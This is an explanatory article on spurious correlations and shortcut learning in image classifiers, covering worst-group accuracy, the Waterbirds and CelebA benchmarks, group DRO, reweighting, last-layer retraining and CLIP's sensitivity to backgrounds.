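# Spurious correlations in training data: how models that are accurate on average fail on particular groups

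## What a spurious correlation is and how average accuracy hides it

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel". It learns its rule from training examples, which are inputs that people have already labeled with the right answer. A spurious correlation is a link in those examples between the right answer and a property that usually accompanies it but does not determine it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". A classifier that relies on one can be right nearly all the time and still fail on most inputs of a certain kind.

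### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can get nearly every training photograph right by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Such a model would label a cow on a beach "camel". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents roughly this example as a thought experiment.

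*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed the output of a commercial recognition service for three photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two photographs taken at the seaside, "cow" was not among the top five labels, though one of them was labelled "mammal".

The same paper reports an experiment with photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19.06% of photographs from camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations in the same region. Scenery probably isn't the whole reason. When Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting and viewing angle also change with location.

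In the cow example, the *label* is the right answer, cow or camel. The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines or properly indicates the label, here the pixels that show the animal's body. The *spurious attribute* is the property that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it, here the type of ground, grass or sand. The *spurious feature* is the part of the input from which a model can read that attribute, here the pixels around the animal. The attribute and the feature are distinct because the attribute stays the same even when the image shows it poorly. For example, a cow in thick fog still stands on grass, even if the green is hard to see.

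Crossing the label with the spurious attribute gives four *groups*. Each group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the attribute, so in symbols a group is a pair $g = (y, a)$, with $y$ for the label and $a$ for the attribute. A collection of 1,000 photographs might divide like this:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 475 (majority) | 25 (minority) |
| **Camel** | 25 (minority) | 475 (majority) |

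The attribute agrees with the label only in the majority groups, so a model that classifies by landscape alone gets every majority-group example right and every minority-group example wrong.

### Two ways to score the same model

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. A loss function $\ell$ turns each of the model's answers into a penalty, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average penalty over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

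$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer to input $x_i$. The formula does not include the attribute $a$. Every photograph counts the same, so a group counts in proportion to its size. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing the average loss as a sum of group losses, each weighted by the group's share of the data.

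Accuracy splits up in the same way. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of the examples that fall in group $g$, and $\text{Acc}_g$ the fraction of that group which the model gets right. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \pi_g \, \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

Worst-group error is one minus worst-group accuracy.

Now suppose that the 1,000 photographs in the table are a test set, and that the model gets 99% right in each majority group and 40% right in each minority group. The majority groups hold 950 photographs and the minority groups 50, which gives

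$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9405 + 0.0200 = 0.9605$$

The average accuracy is 96.05%. The worst-group accuracy is 40%, which is worse than flipping a coin.

A model that got 96% right in all four groups would have a very slightly lower average accuracy than this one. A model that used only the ground would score 95% on average while getting every example in both minority groups wrong. Raising the minority accuracy from 40% to 90% would add only 2.5 points to the average, and a loss of three points on the majority groups would more than cancel that gain. A developer who chooses models by average accuracy therefore has little reason to choose one that does much better on the minority groups.

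Worst-group accuracy is imprecise because it rests on few examples. With 25 photographs in a group, each photograph changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error at a true accuracy of 40% is about ten points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods for correcting models that rely on spurious correlations. They found that choosing between models on validation data (data set aside for that choice) was unreliable because there were too few minority examples. Pooling the two minority groups gives a steadier number but can hide a difference between them. For example, a pooled accuracy of 40% could come from 20% on cows and 60% on camels.

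### Why a random test set does not help

Developers normally check a model by testing it on a random part of the data held back from training. A random split gives the test examples the same distribution as the training examples (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed), so the test set also contains the training correlation. If 95% of the training cows stand on grass, so do about 95% of the test cows, and a model that classifies the landscape instead of the animal still passes. Collecting a larger test set in the same way only makes the 96.05% estimate more precise.

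Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work well on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

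Arjovsky and colleagues object to the shuffling itself. Their example is MNIST, the popular version of an earlier collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's makers mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets. This made the two sets alike, but it also discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

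In the cow example, the failure still appears in the test set as 30 wrong answers on 50 photographs. Anyone who has recorded the type of ground in each photograph can see it by calculating accuracy separately for each of the four groups. A test set with equal numbers from all four groups would also show it, because the average would fall to 69.5%. But nobody may have thought to record the ground. Or the correlation may be so strong that the minority groups are empty, in which case regrouping the test data can't show the failure.

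In machine learning, this problem is often called the *Clever Hans effect*, which *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes as correct predictions based on the "wrong" features. Many papers, including Geirhos and colleagues', call such a feature a *shortcut* instead. Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s as an animal that could do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in 1907 that Hans was watching the questioners, whose posture and expression changed unconsciously as the taps neared the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. Every exhibition had repeated the cue, much as a random test set repeats the training correlation, and Pfungst exposed Hans's reliance on the cue by removing it.

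### Coincidences, and cues that work in some places

Statisticians call a correlation "spurious" when it is not causal, whether it comes from coincidence or from a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word in other senses. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 framed spuriousness in terms of causation, compared with 126 that framed it in terms of whether a correlation generalizes to new data and 104 in terms of whether it is relevant to the task.

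One is the chance correlation in a small sample. Take ten photographs, five of cows and five of camels, and some irrelevant detail that turns up in half of all photographs, say a cloud in the top left corner. The probability that this detail separates the cows from the camels perfectly is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. With a hundred independent details of the same sort, the probability that at least one of them does so is already about 18%. A model may well latch on to it. But fresh photographs will not repeat the coincidence, so here the ordinary held-out test does its job, and more training data makes the problem go away. The link between cows and grass would survive a million more photographs from the same sources. (Usage varies even on this. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list sampling noise among the causes of spurious correlations.)

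The other related case is a cue that is informative, but more so in some places than in others. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries where cows appear on green pasture in 80% and 90% of cow pictures. Suppose that camels stand on grass 10% of the time everywhere. A green background then multiplies the odds of "cow" rather than "camel" by eight in the first country and nine in the second, so a person looking at a blurred photograph would be right to consider it. On a coast where only 10% of cow pictures show grass, the factor is one, and the background doesn't help tell cows from camels.

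This second kind overlaps heavily with spurious correlation, and no statistic computed from a single dataset will separate them. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task and on where people will use the model. Grass is spurious for a classifier that has to name the animal wherever it stands, but someone who will only ever sort pictures from one farming district can reasonably use it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of birds on land and water backgrounds. If the task were to recognise the habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, like this one, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class.

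### Terms for remedies and for large models

*Reweighting* means training on all the data while giving each group the same total weight. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) does this by multiplying the loss on each example by $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is the fraction of training examples in its group. With the numbers in the table, one cow on sand counts as much as 19 cows on grass.

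*Subsampling* reaches the same balance by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest. For the data in the table, this leaves 25 photographs per group, or 100 in all, and discards the other 900.

An *overparameterized* model is large enough to fit every training example without error. Many different rules would let it do this, so the rule it learns depends on the training procedure and the model's design as well as the data.

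*Memorization* means fitting a training example using details specific to that example, which do not help on new ones. A model might classify one photo of a cow on sand correctly because of a notch in the cow's ear. The model can therefore classify most photos by landscape, memorize the exceptions, and make no training errors.

A linear classifier predicts a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The *margin* of a training point with label $y$ is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. Dividing the margin by the length $\lVert w \rVert$ gives the point's distance from the boundary between the two labels, which is positive if the point is on the correct side. The *max-margin classifier* separates the two labels with the closest training point as far from the boundary as possible. Equivalently, it has the smallest $\lVert w \rVert$ among the classifiers that give every training point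 a margin of at least 1.

None of these definitions explains why a model would rely on the grass when the cow is in plain view. One possible reason, which needs testing, is that the spurious feature (the grass) is less noisy than the core feature (the cow), meaning it varies less among examples where it indicates the same thing.

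## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds

Waterbirds is a real counterpart to the table of cows and camels. Sagawa and colleagues made this set of edited photographs for their 2019 paper on group shifts. The label is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, water or land. The researchers chose every background, so they could set the strength of the correlation and knew which group each image belonged to. Many later papers report results on Waterbirds, which makes it convenient for comparing methods.

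### Building the dataset

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with a mask that marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues used the masks to cut out the birds and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection, Places. The water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds. Every other species counts as a landbird.

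In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives the group sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last group is so small because waterbirds make up only 23% of the 4,795 images, and few of them have a land background.

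In the validation and test sets, half of the waterbirds appear on water and half on land, and the same is true of the landbirds, so bird type and background are uncorrelated. Sagawa and colleagues split the test set this way to get enough minority images for an accurate measurement. According to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), the validation set has 1,200 images and the test set has 5,794, though copies that researchers rebuild from the recipe can differ slightly because of random seeds.

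An even test set complicates the meaning of "average accuracy". Papers on Waterbirds usually measure accuracy in each test group and then weight the four results by the groups' shares of the *training* set. With the bird as the first subscript and the background as the second, this gives

$$\text{average accuracy} = 0.730\,A_{\text{land,land}} + 0.220\,A_{\text{water,water}} + 0.038\,A_{\text{land,water}} + 0.012\,A_{\text{water,land}}$$

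Weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set estimates how accurate the model would be on new images with the same group proportions. A plain average over the test images is much lower than this weighted average for a model that relies on the background. Kumar reports 85.8% overall for an ordinary model, but weighting the same group results by the training proportions gives about 97.0%.

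### Ordinary training, group by group

Sagawa and colleagues gave error rates for each group in the slides for their paper. The table converts these to accuracies. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, and Kumar published the same breakdown for their own ordinary (ERM) models. All of them used ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection.

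| Group | Training images | Sagawa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 79% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 60% | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| Average, training weights | | 97% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Comparing two rows with the same kind of bird shows the effect of the background, since little else differs. In the slides, the error on waterbirds rises from 5% on water to 40% on land, and the error on landbirds rises from 0.4% on land to 21% on water. None of the three networks relies on the background alone, since all of them classify most of the minority images correctly. Waterbirds are also harder than landbirds when the background matches, probably because the networks were trained on fewer than a third as many of them. So the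 40% error on waterbirds on land reflects a shortage of waterbirds as well as the misleading background.

The model in the paper behind the slides and Liu and colleagues' model both have an average accuracy of 97.3%, but their worst-group accuracies are 60.0% and 72.6%, respectively. Waterbirds on land account for only 1.2% of the weight in that average.

### Why published baselines differ

Training time and regularization (limits that keep a network from fitting the training data too closely) account for some of the spread. Sagawa and colleagues varied both. After 300 passes through the data with standard settings, the network got every training image right and 60.0% of the worst group's test images. With a strong penalty on large weights, it got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right and 21.3% of its test images. After a single pass, the figures were 7.1% and 6.7%. Average test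 accuracy was between 93.8% and 97.3% in all three cases.

These numbers suggest that the network first learns rules that suit the majority and fits the exceptions later. The drop in accuracy from 100% in training to 60.0% in testing also suggests that it memorizes many of the exceptions instead of learning what the birds in them have in common.

The choice of which model to report matters too. Liu and colleagues tuned even their ordinary baseline for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and got 72.6%. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did not tune theirs that way and got 68.8%. Luck plays a part as well, since so much depends on 56 images. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list an ordinary baseline of 73.2% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. (Network size also affects the result, which the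 section on CelebA takes up.)

Kumar's 57.3% comes from one run of a network trained to convergence, so it is close to what Sagawa and colleagues found under similar conditions. But a method that starts from 57.3% can gain 15 points just by reaching the baseline reported in other papers. Gains on Waterbirds are therefore hard to interpret without the baseline from the same experiment, and final scores are safer to compare than gains.

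### Retraining only the last layer

In a network like ResNet-50, a long stack of layers turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each label. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land might have no useful features for the bird, or its last layer might give those features too little weight.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

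| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a minority image classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds. The grey-only network, shown in the last row, could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, but its accuracy still fell to 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds may reduce accuracy by themselves, or the network may have already learned to link water with waterbirds from ImageNet.

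The same paper reports that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone. An error then happens when a misleading background contributes more than the bird does. If so, changing the weights in the last layer should repair much of the damage, and the researchers tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

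1. Train the network on all the training images in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take a group-balanced subset of the validation set, with every image from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of those images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets, and average the weights.

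Step 4 is logistic regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the frozen features and $y = \pm 1$ for the label, it looks for

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot \phi(x_i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the balanced subset and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Nothing in the frozen layers had changed, so the information about the bird must have been there already.

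Izmailov and colleagues then tested whether specialized training produces better features by comparing ordinary training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Before they retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Most of group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features.

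The network may have learned about birds from pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many bird photographs, rather than from ordinary training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining strongly affected the quality of the features. Kirichenko and colleagues did recover core features in other datasets without any pretraining. They had less success in an artificial task that paired a simple digit with a complicated picture of a car or truck, when the digit always matched the label.

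The result also depends on the balanced data. Someone has to label the background in each validation image, and the network can't have trained on those images. Retraining the last layer on training images gave worse results, presumably because the network had already memorized the exceptions among them.

### Finding minority examples without group labels

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive, so several methods try to find the minority examples from the network's own behavior. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, relies on the early stage of training, when a network still gets most exceptions wrong. It trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes and collects the training images that the network misclassifies into an error set $E$. It then trains a second network with more weight on those images:

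$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is the number of times each misclassified image counts. On Waterbirds, upweighting these images raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that more than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on *water*, a majority group. When the researchers removed those images, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the shortage of waterbirds. The particular images in the set mattered very little, since swapping each one for a random image from the same group gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%.

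The method still needs some group labels. The first network has to stop training at the right time (between 40 and 60 passes worked well), and the researchers chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, below the ordinary baseline. A small number of labels still helped, with a tenth of the validation set (119 images) giving 86.9% and a twentieth giving 76.0%.

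Kumar tries to avoid the stopping problem by waiting until training has finished. By then the network fits nearly all the training images, so its errors no longer identify the minority. Kumar reasons that blurring should change the predicted label more often for memorized images than for images that fit a general rule. To test this, Kumar blurs each training image over an area about a tenth as wide as the picture. The predicted label changed for 69.6% of waterbirds on land and 70.7% of landbirds on water, compared with 3.5% of waterbirds on water and 7.3% of landbirds on land.

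Landbirds on land are so numerous that even a rate of 7.3% produces many false alarms. Of the 462 images the test flagged, 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar split each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network on images drawn equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with the true group labels gave 85.8%.

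The memorization explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Blur removes the detail in a bird's beak and plumage but leaves a forest green and a lake blue. A label may therefore flip because the network can use only the background, whether or not it had memorized the image. If so, the test would probably work less well for finely detailed spurious features, such as a photographer's signature, which blur would remove. Kumar ran the experiment once, on one dataset and with one size of blur, and did not compare it directly with Just Train Twice.

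Luo and colleagues report a higher score, 89.5%, without group labels in training or model selection. Their method groups the training images by visual similarity and uses an image generator to make more examples of the rarer kinds. It also generates a balanced set for retraining the last layer. The score is still 3.4 points below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with a labelled validation set.

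### Wrong labels and other defects

Waterbirds takes its labels from CUB, which laypeople compiled without supervision by biologists, according to *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018). *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) estimates that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. Most of these errors probably don't affect Waterbirds, because a sparrow mistaken for another sparrow is still labeled a landbird. The share of wrong labels in Waterbirds should therefore be well under 4%.

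Errors that do cross the line between landbird and waterbird also affect the background, because the label determined it. A sparrow that CUB lists as a tern had a 95% chance of getting a water background in the training set. Only the background predicts the recorded label for that image, so training on it rewards reliance on the background. In the test set, a network that recognizes such a sparrow is marked wrong, while one that relies on the water is marked right. Wrong labels therefore lower the best achievable score and slightly exaggerate the gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds.

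The labelling errors can't explain most of that gap. Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds by retraining the last layer of a newer network. Unless their network had learned to reproduce the labelling errors, these errors lower accuracy by at most about three percentage points in any group.

Wrong labels are a bigger worry for methods that look for minority examples among a network's mistakes. A mislabelled image also tends to produce a large loss, so a method such as Just Train Twice will give it extra weight. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately added wrong labels to the training data in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. When they concentrated these labels in the minority groups, even an earlier method designed to cope with label noise performed substantially worse.

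Waterbirds is also easy in one respect, because each image contains one bird that software can separate from its surroundings. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to isolate the objects in an image before classifying them. This brought performance on Waterbirds close to 100%, as long as the method picked out the right object.

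### Unedited photographs and web-trained models

A mallard pasted into a bamboo forest looks unnatural, so a network might fail on the picture for reasons that don't apply to real photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids this problem by using unedited photographs that contain a spurious feature for an ImageNet category but no object from that category. A network that ignores the feature should give the category a low probability. Every network trained only on the standard version of ImageNet was heavily influenced by the spurious features. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

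Networks trained on data from the web might do better, because their training images show animals in far more settings. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP learns to match images with descriptions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", without any training on the task (*zero-shot* classification).

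*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. These gaps are smaller than those of the ordinary networks above, but CLIP had not been trained on the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, so any link it makes between bird and background comes from its web data. CLIP did worse in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), where it had to tell spiders from crabs. It correctly classified only about 42% of spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing.

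Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same effect in unedited photographs. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains pictures of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), they removed low-quality and ambiguous pictures by hand. The pictures of each animal are divided into a common group, with a typical background, and a counter group, with a less usual but realistic one. One CLIP-type model's accuracy on polar bears fell from 97.62% on snow to 70.91% on grass. Wang and colleagues found such drops across CLIP models with different designs and training data, though larger models and better data reduced them.

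They also found that the backgrounds in CounterAnimal had little influence on networks trained on ImageNet. This seems to contradict *From What to How* (2025), which found CLIP *more* robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The way each team picked its test images may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier test sets mostly target the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks, which favors CLIP. CounterAnimal targets CLIP's own weaknesses, which probably tilts the comparison the other way. Neither result settles which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general. (A later section returns to disagreements between benchmarks.)

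Backgrounds also can't be the only cause of the gap between CounterAnimal's common and counter groups. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from its photographs and found that a gap remained. A polar bear on grass may also have a dirtier coat or stand farther from the camera, for example. Waterbirds avoids this problem because the editing changes only the background.

Later work has tried to get closer to that kind of control. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal to build a version of the Waterbirds task from unedited photographs. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, shows each animal on only one background during training, and includes the swapped combinations in the test. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) goes back to editing, placing objects from 33 categories in scenes that include snow, desert and indoor settings.

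*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) aims to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds without retraining it. The method splits parts of the last four layers of one CLIP model into 4,096 components and describes each with a short list of concepts. A language model rates how strongly each list relates to backgrounds or locations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the method switches off every component that scores 3 or more. Like last-layer retraining, this approach assumes that a network stores information about the background separately enough from information about the bird that the first can be reduced while the second is kept.

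## CelebA: hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities

CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, contains a correlation that nobody designed. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as eyeglasses, a smile or blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA alongside Waterbirds in their 2019 paper, training models to predict whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, which CelebA records only as male or not male.

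The core feature is hair colour. The spurious feature is gender, which is harder to isolate than a background because a network can infer it from many parts of a face. Delzer and Bender mention beards, chins, eyebrows, makeup and hairstyle. Hair belongs to both features, since its colour gives the label and its length is a clue to gender. No mask could separate the two features the way one separates a bird from its background.

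The 162,770 training photographs divide like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Blond** | 22,880 (14%) | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| **Not blond** | 71,629 (44%) | 66,874 (41%) |

Women make up 94% of the blond people in CelebA and 52% of everyone else, so only the "blond" label is strongly associated with one gender. Women who are not blond break the link between "woman" and "blond", but they are the largest group, so in practice the minority group is blond men.

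Gender alone is a poor predictor of the label. Labeling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" would get only 55% of the training photographs right, while labeling everyone "not blond" would get 85%. But gender is useful in combination with the hair, for example when the hair could be dark blond or light brown. About one woman in four is blond, compared with one man in 49, so the odds of "blond" are about 15 times lower for a man. A network that takes this into account will make fewer mistakes overall, but it will need much stronger evidence to label a man "blond".

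Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on these photographs. It correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs in every group and 94.8% of the test photographs on average, but only 41.1% of the test photographs in the worst group. Blond men are at a disadvantage because the training set contains few of them and because the correlation between hair colour and gender favours the wrong answer for them.

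The gap between groups may have other causes too. Men's hair tends to be shorter, so it takes up less of the picture. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and the errors could be more common in one group than another. Waterbirds allows a fairly clean comparison of the same kind of bird on two backgrounds, but CelebA has no photographs of the same head of hair on a man and on a woman, so the gap can't be attributed to gender alone.

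Worst-group accuracy is also harder to measure on CelebA. Its photographs were collected, so Sagawa and colleagues couldn't balance the test set by making more images of the rarest group, as they did for Waterbirds. In one comparison, they report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which corresponds to a group of only about 180 test photographs.

### Group DRO, step by step

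Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training examples in group $g$. Training then looks for

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Other researchers had already proposed this objective. Sagawa and colleagues contributed a stable way to train large networks with it, which keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts the weights as training goes on:

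1. Give all groups equal weight, so that each of the four CelebA groups starts at 0.25.
2. Draw a batch of training examples and calculate the loss of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta_q L_g}$, where $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights change. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, and return to step 2.

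In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

where $\eta_\theta$ is the usual step size for the parameters. Suppose that the loss is 1.2 for blond men, 0.3 for blond women, 0.1 for other men and 0.05 for other women. With $\eta_q = 1$, a large value that makes the effect easy to see, one update raises the weight of blond men from 25% to 49%. The other weights fall to 20%, 16% and 15%. If all four losses were equal, the weights would stay where they were.

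An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their method changes the group weights gradually to avoid sudden switches between groups, and it adds less than 5% to the running time. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a neural network's loss is not convex.

Reweighting also gives small groups more influence, but it sets the weights in advance from the group sizes, so it can't adjust when a small group is easy to learn or a large one is hard. With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, though finding it is no easier than running group DRO. Such weights may not exist when the loss is non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of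 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

On CelebA, group DRO did modestly better than reweighting, which here meant drawing each group equally often. After tuning each method on validation data, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with reweighting and 88.9% with group DRO. Average accuracy was 94.9% for ordinary training and 92.9% for both of the others.

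### When the network can fit everything

Those results depend on strong regularization. The table gives the CelebA results for standard settings, for a penalty on large weights 1,000 times the usual strength, and for a single pass through the training data.

| Setting | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
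| Standard | Group DRO | 100% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | Ordinary | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| One pass | Ordinary | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| One pass | Group DRO | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

With standard settings, group DRO did not improve test accuracy on the worst group. A network that fits every training photograph has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, has almost nothing left to reduce, even if the network has only memorized the blond men.

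Regularization stops the network from fitting every training photograph, so it makes some mistakes in training, and the objective determines which groups they occur in. With ordinary training, most are on blond men because there are so few of them. With group DRO, the mistakes are more evenly distributed. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so the improvement from group DRO carries over to new photographs. Without group DRO, regularization lowered accuracy on the worst group, as the rows for ordinary training show.

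Group DRO failed less completely on Waterbirds under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues describe it as performing similarly to ordinary training there, but its worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. A strong penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6%.

Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and test. One correction is to add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The added term is larger for small groups, so the network fits them more closely. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less from group to group.

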